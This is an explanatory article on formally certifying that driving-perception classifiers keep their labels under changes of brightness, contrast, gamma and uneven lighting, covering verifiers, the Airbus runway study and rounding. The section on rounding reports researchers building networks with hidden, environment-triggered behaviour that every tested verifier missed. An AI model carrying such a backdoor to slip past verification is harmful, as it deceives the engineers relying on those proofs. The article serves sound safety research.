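# Formal certificates for driving perception under changes of light: what they prove, what they leave open, and how they are explained to people

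## What a certificate of stable classification says

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network behaves in a stated way for every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody has tried. In work on automated driving, the network is often an image classifier, which takes the numbers making up a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The classifier is fitted to many labelled example pictures. Dusk, a shadow or a different camera setting changes the numbers in an image but not the meaning of the sign. A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same for every image in a stated set of such altered images, not a regulatory approval. With randomized smoothing, a method for larger networks, the certificate is a statistical guarantee with a stated error probability.

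Classifiers do fail under changes this simple. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that an attacker picking random brightness changes within ±40% could reduce the accuracy of a then state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 74.4% to 21.8%. Newer classifiers may well do better, but higher average accuracy does not prove that any particular sign will be classified correctly under such changes.

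### From the sign to the planner

Suppose a car approaches a speed-limit sign in the late afternoon. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes how an image of such a sign reaches the vehicle's software, without tying the description to one manufacturer. Light bounces off the sign and passes through a lens to the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. The elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. The best-known mosaic, the Bayer pattern, has one red, one blue and two green filters in every block of four. A read-out circuit turns the measured light into digital numbers, which are higher where the scene sends more light towards the camera.

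Pixel values also depend on the exposure, meaning how much light the sensor gathers for one picture. Exposure is hard to set for driving scenes because very bright and very dark areas often occur together. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) explains that too short an exposure leaves large parts of the image dark, while too long an exposure saturates them. In saturated areas, pixel values reach their maximum, and differences in brightness above that level are lost. Of the three exposure methods the paper compares, the one that sets exposure by the brightest part of the image gave the worst results.

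An image signal processor then turns the raw numbers into an ordinary colour picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual stages in approximate order. The processor subtracts the black level (a constant offset of the sensor), fills in the missing colours at each pixel, removes noise, corrects the colours, compresses the range between bright and dark (tone mapping) and finally applies a gamma curve, which is discussed below. It typically also cuts the number of bits per pixel, according to Kühr and colleagues, and may crop, scale or compress the picture.

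After a detector has found the sign and cut out the region around it, the classifier computes a score for each class on its list and labels the sign with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class, so the label holds as long as the margin stays above zero. Planning and control software then uses the label. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speed limit or a stop sign that serves as input to a controller. The software can also use one picture to adjust the exposure of the next.

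A certificate for the classifier covers one step, from finished pixel values to label. It accounts for light, lens, exposure and image processor only through the range of pixel values that someone chose to include in the claim.

### The German traffic sign images

Researchers often study that link on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of video recorded from a moving car in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It holds 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes. Each sign appears in 30 images from one drive past it, small and coarse in some and larger, sometimes blurred, in others. The test set has 12,630 images. The team put all images of a given sign in either the training set or the test set, because a network could otherwise score well on near-copies of its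 training images.

Claims about light depend partly on how the GTSRB images were recorded. The camera set its exposure automatically, and the dataset's makers converted raw Bayer data to colour afterwards, so every image has already gone through a short version of the chain above. All of the driving took place in daytime. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sorts images from the ten largest GTSRB classes into a dark and a bright group, and reports that baseline classifiers reach only about 50% test accuracy across the shift in brightness. It wrongly describes the dark images as taken at night; more likely, the signs were in shade or against a bright sky. The drop in accuracy is still informative, but a certificate that starts from a GTSRB image covers only a daytime photograph and computed variants of it.

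### Brightness, contrast and gamma as formulas

Write each pixel value as a number x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The usual model of a change in brightness and contrast gives every pixel the new value

x' = a·x + b

with the same a and b across the whole image. Huamán, in *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, calls a the gain and b the bias, and links them with contrast and brightness respectively. Raising b lifts all pixels by the same amount. Raising a spreads the values further apart, and a value of a below 1 squeezes them together, which makes the picture flatter.

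Both operations loosely resemble steps inside the camera. In the processor that *ISP4ML* (2019) models, black-level correction subtracts a constant and white balance multiplies each colour channel by a gain. But those steps happen early in the processing, whereas the formula applies to the finished picture, after a tone-mapping step that in the same processor depends on each pixel's surroundings. The effect of a real change of daylight on the finished picture therefore may not match any single pair (a, b).

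Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1. Where a·x + b lands outside, software sets the value to the nearer limit, so the full formula is

x' = min(max(a·x + b, 0), 1).

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) includes this clipping in the change it verifies. Clipping destroys information. For example, two pixels at 0.8 and 0.9, shifted by b = 0.3, both become 1, and no later step can recover the difference. Huamán shows the effect on an underexposed photograph. A gain of 1.3 and a shift of 40 (on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use) brighten the picture overall, but much of the detail in the clouds turns white.

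Gamma is a power law, x' = x^γ. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so it needs no clipping, but it changes the values in between by different amounts. With γ = 0.5, a dark pixel at 0.04 rises to 0.2, while a bright one at 0.81 rises only to 0.9. A γ above 1 darkens the picture. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) treats this exponent as one of the adjustable settings of a camera's processor, so a vehicle could well encounter such a change. A proof over a range of a and b does not in general cover gamma changes, because a power curve is not a straight line.

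Formulas for brightness and contrast also differ between papers. Li and colleagues shift first and scale afterwards, x' = e^k·(x + b), so the scaling also enlarges or shrinks the shift. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, a case study with Airbus, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) scale around a fixed mean value μ, so that x' = μ + c·(x − μ). Here a = c and b = μ·(1 − c), which gives a line in the plane of a and b rather than a rectangle. "Robust to a 20% change in contrast" can therefore refer to different perturbation sets (the exact sets of images over which a claim holds), depending on the formula.

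### Local robustness

Fix one image x, a range for a and a range for b. Let T(x; a, b) be the altered image, clipping included. Let f_c be the score of the class c that the network gives the original image, and f_j the score of any other class j. The classifier is locally robust at x over these ranges if

f_c(T(x; a, b)) − f_j(T(x; a, b)) > 0

for every a and every b in the ranges and every class j other than c. Put differently, the lowest margin over the whole range is positive. Mohapatra and colleagues state the property in this form. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) phrases it as a precondition and a postcondition, as for ordinary software: if a picture is slightly brighter or darker than a given picture of a dog, then the network's label for it is "dog".

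Testing settings one by one cannot establish this, because a and b can take any real value in their ranges. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of a classifier that passes at rotations of 30° and 30.00009° but may still fail at some angle in between. A camera that delivers whole numbers from 0 to 255 can, however, produce only finitely many pictures, and for a pure brightness shift in whole steps one could run the network on all of them. Once the gain varies as well, the number of distinct pictures grows very quickly. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, handles the range as a whole. It can do this by bound propagation, for example, which pushes the range through the network layer by layer and yields limits that the scores cannot cross.

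A proof for b within ±0.2 also covers ±0.1, and a failure within ±0.1 is also a failure within ±0.2. Elboher and colleagues use this to run the verifier fewer times.

### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image of only two pixels, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, and a classifier with two classes, "stop" and "other", whose margin in favour of "stop" is

m = x₁ − 2·x₂ + 0.2.

On the unchanged image m = 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the label is "stop". Real networks are not linear like this one, but here the whole proof fits on a line. Replacing x₁ with 0.7a + b and x₂ with 0.3a + b gives

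m = (0.7a + b) − 2·(0.3a + b) + 0.2 = 0.1a − b + 0.2.

The margin falls as a decreases or b increases. For a between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1, the lowest margin is therefore 0.18, at a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Clipping does not affect this result because the pixel values stay between 0.14 and 0.94. Since the lowest margin is above zero, the label holds for all of the infinitely many settings in the range.

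The point a = 0.8, b = 0.3 lies outside the certified region. The margin there is −0.02, so the label changes, but this does not contradict the certificate.

At a = 1.2 and b = 0.3, clipping changes the label. Without it, the pixels would be 1.14 and 0.66 and the margin would be 0.02, so the label would stay the same. But a pixel cannot exceed 1, so the first pixel is clipped to 1, the margin falls to −0.12, and the label flips. Somebody who left clipping out of the formula could prove the label stable at a setting where it changes in the real picture.

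Most early verification tools dealt with a different perturbation set, the pixel-wise ball, in which each pixel may move independently by up to a fixed amount. A proof over a ball large enough to hold all the certified light settings can fail because the ball also contains images that no such setting produces. In the example, the first pixel moves by up to 0.24 and the second by up to 0.16, so the smallest such ball around the original image has radius 0.24. That ball also contains the image (0.46, 0.54), whose margin is 0.46 − 1.08 + 0.2 = −0.42. The proof over the ball correctly fails, because this image has another label. But no brightness or contrast setting with a positive gain can make the second pixel brighter than the first, as it is in this image. Giving each pixel its own radius helps, but not enough, since the margin is still −0.26 when x₁ falls to 0.46 and x₂ rises to 0.46.

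| Image | Pixels | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.30 | stop |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.1 (worst certified setting) | (0.66, 0.34) | 0.18 | stop |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | (0.86, 0.54) | −0.02 | other |
| a = 1.2, b = 0.3, clipped | (1.00, 0.66) | −0.12 | other |
| γ = 0.5 | (0.84, 0.55) | about −0.06 | other |
| Worst corner of the ball of radius 0.24 | (0.46, 0.54) | −0.42 | other |

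The gap is much wider on real images, where a pixel-wise ball lets thousands of pixels vary independently, though only two numbers set the light. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the gap on a small GTSRB network for changes of lightness, which is closely related to brightness. Using a pixel-wise ball, they certified lightness changes of 0.0025 on average, on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white. Giving each pixel its own radius raised that to 0.005. A proof over the lightness setting itself reached 0.134, before any refinement.

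### Stable labels and correct labels

A proof of local robustness compares the network's label for one image with its labels for altered versions of that image. The sign's true class is not part of the definition, so a network that returned "stop" for every picture would be locally robust everywhere.

Huang and colleagues trace the difficulty to a missing specification. An engineer can write down what a braking routine should output, but the only standard for classifying a picture is the label a person would give it. They therefore assume that the user can mark out a region around an image in which every picture plainly has the same class, and they call a decision safe if the network's label does not change inside that region. The proof is then only as meaningful as the user's choice of region. For example, b = 1 turns every pixel white, so keeping the original label there would be a defect.

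The annotation on a labelled test image gives the correct label. If the network's label for the original image matches it, the alterations leave the sign readable, and the certificate holds, then the network is correct on every image in the perturbation set. This is why Elboher and colleagues ran their queries only around the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that their network classified correctly. Around the other 197, a proof could at best have shown that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the set. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure in this field, is likewise the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate over the stated set.

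A car on the road has no annotation to check the classifier's label against. Suppose dirt on a sign makes the classifier read an "80" as a "60", by a wide margin. A certificate for that frame could correctly prove that no change of brightness and contrast within a large range would alter the label, but the car would still have the wrong speed limit. Evidence that the label is right has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from map data or from the classifier's record on labelled images. Certificates for test images also do not carry over to a new frame, which is a new x and needs its own proof. Some conditions, including glare, are not covered by these formulas.

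### Sound and complete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists three possible outputs of a verifier: true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which here means values of a and b at which the label changes.

A verifier used for safety must be sound, even if it is not complete. Szász and colleagues define completeness slightly more narrowly, as returning "true" for every true property, and point out that this is easy to achieve. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, but it also returns "true" for any false property whose counterexamples it misses. Methods that are sound but incomplete are also common. In the two-pixel example, a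 proof over the ball would have covered the light settings too, but its failure does not show whether the classification is stable under those settings. Complete methods avoid this problem, but the time they need can grow very steeply with the size of the network.

In practice, verifiers have limited time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines one instance of the problem as a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong result. A timeout on a traffic sign image is not evidence that the label is unstable, although a table of certified accuracy counts it the same way as a failure.

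A certificate for the mathematical network may also fail to hold for the program that runs it. Verifiers normally prove theorems about exact real numbers, but a vehicle's computer rounds at every step, and the result can depend on the precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that is triggered by particular features of the computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed it. Such an attack requires someone involved in making the network. For an honest network with a lowest margin like the 0.18 above, rounding seems unlikely to matter much, but a certificate about the exact network does not itself rule out that it does.

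When the margin is close to zero, the problem can arise without an attacker. Ladner and colleagues had to decide how a competition should judge counterexamples whose outputs satisfy the conditions in one implementation but narrowly miss them in another. They chose a single reference program and put misses of up to 0.0001 in a separate category. Counterexamples in that category earn full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. The researchers concede that this makes the verdicts reproducible for the competition but still dependent on the implementation.

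## Proofs over a stated range of brightness and contrast

A deterministic proof about light can establish that, for a given image of a stop sign, the network returns "stop" at every gain between 0.8 and 1.2 and every shift between −0.1 and 0.1. An engineer can compare these limits with the settings of a camera and its image processor to judge whether the range is wide enough. The radius of a pixel-wise ball is harder to judge because no camera setting corresponds to it. The proof also has no error probability, because it doesn't rely on a random sample of images that could make the network look better than it is.

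Testing only a sample of brightness shifts can miss many failures. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, ran an image classifier on one photograph at every whole-number brightness shift from −100 to 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. The shifts that changed the label followed no obvious pattern. Even a search guided by the network's gradients missed most of them. The exhaustive check found up to 64.8 times as many failures.

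The proof is also easier to find with only two unknowns, brightness and contrast, than with the 3,072 numbers in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels.

### Light settings as the first layers of the network

Verifiers typically take a network and an interval for each of its inputs. When the inputs are pixels, these intervals form the pixel-wise ball again. Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by using the light settings as inputs instead. They fix the image and put a few extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers compute the altered picture from the light settings, and the verifier works on the combined network.

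This is possible because the photometric formula has the same form as an ordinary layer. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and then usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a·x + b the pixel x is a known number once the image is fixed, so it can serve as a weight. For the two-pixel image used earlier, with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, the first extra layer is

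z₁ = 0.7·a + 1·b
z₂ = 0.3·a + 1·b

with a and b as its only inputs. Clipping needs nothing but ReLU:

min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

If z is a pixel's value after the brightness and contrast change, clipping it to the range 0 to 1 gives ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Both terms are 0 when z is below 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is active, and it equals z. Above 1, the two terms differ by exactly 1. Two ReLU neurons per pixel therefore compute the whole formula exactly, and the result is passed to the classifier's own first layer.

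Mohapatra and colleagues write changes of hue, saturation and lightness as extra layers in the same way. The functions in these layers need not be ReLUs, as long as the verifier can bound each one above and below by straight lines. Gamma would also fit, since x^γ = exp(γ·ln x). A layer with γ as its only input, ln x as its weights and the exponential as its function would produce the altered picture (black pixels stay at 0).

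Because the pixel values have become weights, every image needs its own combined network. Elboher and colleagues avoid this for pure brightness changes by keeping the image as an input and adding one extra neuron for the shift b, connected to every pixel with weight 1. The same network then serves for every image. Holding the image inputs fixed gives a pure brightness query, and letting them vary a little gives brightness and noise together. This method does not work for contrast, because the unknown gain would multiply an unknown pixel value, and most verifiers handle only linear operations. If the image is fixed, gain and shift together remain linear.

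### Intervals, lines and splits

With the extra layers in place, the verifier has to show that the lowest margin over the range is positive. Suppose the margin of a very small network depends on the brightness shift b as

m(b) = 0.3 + ReLU(b + 0.1) − ReLU(b), for b between −0.4 and 0.4.

Up to b = −0.1, both ReLUs are zero and the margin is 0.3. The margin then rises to 0.4 at b = 0 and stays there. Its true minimum is 0.3, so the label is stable. The difference of the two ReLUs is the earlier clipping formula with limits 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1. A verifier cannot trace the full curve this way for a large network, so it computes a lower bound on the margin.

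The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. Here b + 0.1 lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. ReLU(b) lies between 0 and 0.4. The lowest value consistent with these intervals is 0.3 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the proof fails although the property is true. This bound combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, which requires b ≤ −0.1, with the largest value of the second, which requires b = 0.4. No single b meets both conditions, but the method bounds each ReLU separately and ignores that both depend on the same b.

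Linear bounds keep that record. Instead of two numbers, the verifier stores for each ReLU a straight line below it and a straight line above it, both written in terms of b. Over this range ReLU(b) never exceeds the line 0.5·b + 0.2, which connects its two end points. Below ReLU(b + 0.1) runs the line s·(b + 0.1), for any slope s between 0 and 1. Putting the two together gives

m(b) ≥ 0.3 + s·(b + 0.1) − (0.5·b + 0.2) = 0.1 + 0.1·s + (s − 0.5)·b

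With s = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.5·b, whose lowest value is 0, at b = −0.4. This improves on −0.1 but doesn't prove the property, because the margin has to be positive. With s = 0.5, the terms in b cancel and the bound is 0.15 everywhere, which proves the property. No other slope gives a higher minimum in this example.

CROWN is the best-known family of methods of this kind. Its current version, α,β-CROWN, came first in the 2026 competition of Ladner and colleagues. According to them, it adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, so it looks for good slopes automatically. It can also process many pieces of a problem in parallel on a graphics processor.

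The other remedy is to split the range into pieces. Even plain intervals succeed on the example when applied separately to [−0.4, 0], [0, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.4]. Each ReLU's output varies less over a short piece, so treating the two ReLUs as independent adds less error.

| Method | Range of b | Proved lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.4, 0.4] | −0.1 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 1 | [−0.4, 0.4] | 0 |
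| Linear bounds, lower slope 0.5 | [−0.4, 0.4] | 0.15 |
| Intervals | [−0.4, 0] | 0.3 |
| Intervals | [0, 0.2] | 0.2 |
| Intervals | [0.2, 0.4] | 0.2 |
| True minimum | [−0.4, 0.4] | 0.3 |

Branch and bound makes splitting systematic. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole range. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the range and bounds each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until none remain, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. It can also split on whether a particular ReLU is active. In the example, one split at b = 0, where ReLU(b) switches on, is enough to find the exact minimum. For b ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and the margin is 0.3 + (b + 0.1) − b = 0.4. For b ≤ 0, the second ReLU is zero and the first cannot be negative, so the margin is at least 0.3.

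Having few unknowns helps most when the range is split into smaller boxes. Cutting the range of each unknown into ten pieces gives 10 boxes for brightness alone, 100 for brightness with contrast, and 10³⁰⁷² for 3,072 independent pixels.

On a GTSRB traffic-sign network with four layers of 256 neurons, Mohapatra and colleagues raised the average certified change in lightness from 0.134 to 0.332 by splitting the range. A grid search found label changes at 0.365 on average, so a better verifier could add little. For saturation, the certified change was 0.435 and the grid search found label changes at 0.444. Training on pictures with altered lightness raised the certified change in lightness to 0.362 and the grid search figure to 0.398.

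These averages cover only 200 random test images. The comparison used "random targeted attacks", which suggests that each proof ruled out one randomly chosen wrong class rather than all 42. When the researchers varied brightness and contrast together, they let contrast change by at most 5%.

The researchers also prove a theorem that helps explain why changes of light are easier to certify than changes of geometry. If one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of those images. A blend of two rotated pictures of a 3 can look like an 8, so no single pass can cover a wide range of rotations. Without a refinement, they would have needed to split the range into about 40,000 pieces. Blending two pictures that differ only in gain and shift gives a picture with a gain and shift in between, as long as no pixel clips. The theorem therefore barely limits certification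 for moderate changes of light.

### Trying every picture instead

A proof over a continuous range may be unnecessary because cameras record each pixel as a whole number. Pei and colleagues built a tool, VeriVis, on this observation. As the gain rises, the picture stays the same until some pixel changes to its next whole number, so it is enough to test one gain between each pair of changes. They count at most 32,512 such values for gains from 0.5 to 2, and only 200 for shifts from −100 to 100. Neither count grows with the size of the image, since every pixel takes one of 256 values.

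The tool needs no access to the network's weights. On a laptop with a graphics card, checking all brightness shifts for one image took 5 seconds on VGG-19, a large image classifier, and checking all contrast gains took 225 seconds. The researchers also checked brightness on commercial recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. They did not check contrast on these services because of delays and cost, which would have been about $33 per image at $0.001 per query.

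Four of the tested networks predict a steering angle from a car's front camera. A change in the picture counted as a violation if it moved the prediction by more than 0.1. Averaged over ten images, between 36 and 90 of the 200 brightness shifts caused violations, depending on the network, and so did between about 5,800 and 18,500 of the contrast gains. A shift of 100 is almost 40% of the full scale, so some of these pictures must have been badly washed out. The paper also reports that an average of 31.7% of images were verified without any violation, but that figure covers smoothing, erosion, dilation and mirror images, not changes of light.

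Exhaustive checking takes much longer when changes combine. VeriVis checks combinations by pairing every value of one parameter with every value of the other. At the speed measured for VGG-19, repeating the contrast sweep for each of the 200 shifts would take about 12.5 hours for one image. The pairing also assumes that the software rounds the picture after each step. Software that applies gain and shift together and rounds once at the end can produce pictures that the pairing misses.

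When the only change to an 8-bit picture is a brightness shift, running the network on every possible shift is quick and convincing. A proof over a continuous range is worth the extra work when several unknowns vary at once, or when the altered pixel values are no longer whole numbers, for example because the software resizes the picture afterwards.

### The Airbus runway study

The fullest industrial example concerns aircraft. Airbus collected video on 400 flights over two years for its autonomous taxi, take-off and landing project, which ended in 2020. Elboher and colleagues cut greyscale images of objects out of the taxiing videos, reduced them to 32 × 32 pixels and sorted them into four classes, which were aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). Their classifier has roughly 8,000 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 85.3%. It is a prototype that they say is not intended for real-life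 use. The study appeared at an avionics conference in San Diego in 2024.

They used Marabou, an open-source verifier that translates the network and the property into constraints and searches for a solution that would violate the property. It had up to 22,500 seconds (a little over six hours) for each query and 80 hours for each image. They tested brightness shifts of up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and noise in a pixel-wise ball of radius 0.05 to 0.2, both alone and combined with brightness shifts. For contrast, they scaled each picture around a mean pixel value of 0.2585, with a gain that could differ from 1 by up to 10% in the narrowest range and 90% in the widest.

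| Change | Allowed size | Images proved stable | Images with a counterexample | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 30% | 1,009 | 136 | 0 |
| Contrast | 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
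| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 correctly classified images. The brightness and noise rows cover 1,097, because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time. Those may well have been harder cases, so leaving them out could make the brightness results look slightly too good. Over the whole test set of 1,342 images, certified accuracy is about 75% both at a brightness shift of 0.3 and at 30% contrast.

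Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. However, part of the difference follows from the definitions. Noise of size 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to 0.1, which includes every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so the noise result could not have been better than the brightness result at the same size. A proof must also cover the worst possible noise, chosen to fool the network, and random sensor noise is usually far less harmful. The study adds a measure of the gap, 14 proofs against 1,073. Proofs for brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average, while proofs for noise of 0.1 took about 1,900 seconds.

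When noise and brightness shifts were combined, the results mostly reflected the sensitivity to noise. With noise of 0.05 and brightness shifts of up to 0.4, 69 images remained provably stable and 533 had counterexamples. (The next entry in the published table, for shifts of up to 0.5, is probably best ignored because its counts add up to 1,145 images when there should be at most 1,097.) The study did not vary brightness and contrast together.

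More seriously, the encoding, as the paper describes it, has no clipping step. The average pixel value is around 0.26, so a shift of −0.3 makes a typical pixel negative, which no camera would output. A camera would record those pixels as exactly zero, and the proved set does not include that image. This affects the proofs for small shifts less than those for 0.3 and above, although even a small shift pushes some very dark pixels out of range. Two ReLUs per pixel would have fixed this, but would have made the network to verify larger.

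A proof for a wide range also covers the narrower ones, so the researchers could skip many queries, each of which may take the verifier minutes or hours. For contrast, they ran a binary search over the nine sizes, which needed 3,915 calls to the verifier, 62% fewer than one call per image and size. For brightness and noise, they arranged the queries in a grid and started with the least brightness and the most noise. After a counterexample, every query with the same noise and more brightness must also fail, so the search moves to less noise. After a proof, every query with the same brightness and less noise must hold, so the search moves to more brightness. The length of the path through the grid grows with the grid's longer side instead of its area. This search took 13,231 calls, and the researchers deduced the answers to the other 59% of the queries.

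### Brightness that varies across the picture

A single gain and shift treat the whole image alike. When low sun lights one side of a sign more than the other, or a lens darkens the corners, brightness changes gradually from place to place. A smooth variation of this kind is called a bias field, a term familiar from medical scanning. One common way to write it is to multiply each pixel by a polynomial in its position:

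x'(i, j) = x(i, j) · Σ c_kl · iᵏ · jˡ

For a fixed image this is linear in the coefficients c_kl, so a bias field can also be written as an extra layer. If the powers k and l each run from 0 to 3, there are 16 coefficients. This matches a benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), which puts a fully connected layer with 16 inputs before an eight-layer classifier for small photographs. Each input may vary by up to 0.06, and the verifier has five minutes per image.

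The benchmark follows *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021). That paper adds the bias-field layer, input-range splitting and GPU support to an existing verifier, and applies it to networks of up to 11 million parameters.

Bias fields are a particularly clear example of why plain intervals are too crude, because thousands of pixels depend on the same few coefficients. In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) used bounds during training so that the network would learn to be certifiable, and found that interval bounds were often very loose. Switching to symbolic bounds, which keep track of the shared inputs much as linear bounds do, raised certified robustness by up to 31% and also improved accuracy.

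The claim becomes harder to interpret, though. If positions run from 0 to 1 and each of the 16 coefficients may be off by 0.06, the brightness of one corner can change by at most 6%, while that of the opposite corner can change by as much as 96%. An engineer would probably want the limit stated in pixel brightness, not coefficients. A bias field of this form is also smooth, so it can't represent sharp-edged shadows, such as that of a lamp post across a sign.

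### What has been done on cars

The closest work to driving cameras is by Mohapatra and colleagues, on GTSRB images, and by Pei and colleagues, on steering networks. Neither group tested a manufacturer's perception system.

One study with a carmaker does use a formal verifier, but for laser sensors rather than cameras. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues worked with AUDI on a network that parks a simulated e-tron, controlling throttle, brake and steering based on distances from 61 laser beams and some vehicle signals. They used Marabou to check that, in three tight situations, the network would not take specific dangerous actions, such as accelerating hard while turning towards a neighbouring car. The network passed all six checks on clean input.

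Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise to the laser readings, 1,000 times for each noise level. In one check, 11% of cases ended in the forbidden action. At high noise levels the car often stayed where it was, which would leave time to hand control back to the driver. These observations are useful but come from sampling. In each check the input was a single recorded situation, with or without one draw of noise, so running the network once would have given the same answer. They name proofs over ranges of input as future work.

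### Rounding

All the bounds above assume exact arithmetic, so Szász and colleagues' objection about rounding applies to them. For a network that was not built to exploit rounding errors, a fairly simple answer is to require a margin large enough to cover those errors, not just a positive one.

If a computer adds n products in single precision and their absolute values sum to S, the result is off by at most about n · S · 6 × 10⁻⁸, whatever the order of addition. For 1,024 products with S = 10, that is about 0.0006. Later layers can magnify such errors, so an engineer has to work out the total for the actual network. If no score is off by more than e, the margin is off by at most 2e, so it is enough to prove that the exact margin always exceeds 2e instead of 0. In the ReLU example, the bound of 0.15 leaves room for an error of almost 0.075 in each score.

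This calculation also protects against sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the example from the first section. The terms are so large that the formula allows an error of about 6, so a proof that includes this error fails, as it should. A network whose behaviour is hidden by huge numbers would be rejected as unprovable, although some harmless networks might be too.

Rounding in the picture itself causes far larger errors than rounding inside a single-precision sum. A gain of 1.1 turns a pixel value of 101 into 111.1, but an 8-bit camera delivers 111. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel can be off by about 0.002, which puts the delivered picture slightly outside the set {a·x + b}. A careful proof therefore lets each pixel of every altered picture vary by that small amount. This brings back thousands of unknowns, but their range is so narrow that the bounds should loosen only a little.

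The verifier also rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as running in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so a reported lower bound of 0.0000001 deserves little trust unless the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Elboher and colleagues hope to make their results more reliable by using a version of Marabou that writes out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

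Many embedded chips run networks in 8-bit integers. If the vehicle's chip does, the deployed network is a different function from the trained one and needs its own proof. An exhaustive checker such as VeriVis runs the deployed program itself, so its result for 200 brightness shifts of one picture already accounts for every rounding step on that machine.

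## Statistical certificates for larger networks

The classifier in the Airbus study has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and takes images of 32 × 32 pixels. Many image classifiers in ordinary use are far larger, so some researchers accept a guarantee with a small, stated chance of error instead of an exact proof. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues argue in *General Lipschitz* (2023) that solver-based verifiers give complete answers but do not scale, and usually handle only simple network designs. Verifiers may have improved since then.

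### Exact verification in 2026

The 2026 competition of Ladner and colleagues includes a benchmark on traffic signs. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained three networks on the German dataset GTSRB, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The networks are binarized, meaning that weights or the signals between layers can only be −1 or +1. This saves memory and energy, which are scarce in a vehicle. The best of the three reaches 96% accuracy on the dataset. The task is to determine whether a test image keeps its label when each pixel changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255. There are 45 such instances, with up to eight minutes for each.

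No tool proved any of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, the runner-up Vibecheck for 22 and third-placed PyRAT for one. The other tools solved none.

Most of this failure lies with the networks, not the verifiers, because a verifier that finds a counterexample has answered correctly. α,β-CROWN left nine instances undecided. Binarization probably made those harder, because a neuron that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero is difficult to enclose between two straight lines. The benchmark also provides little evidence about changes of light, because its perturbation sets let every pixel vary independently.

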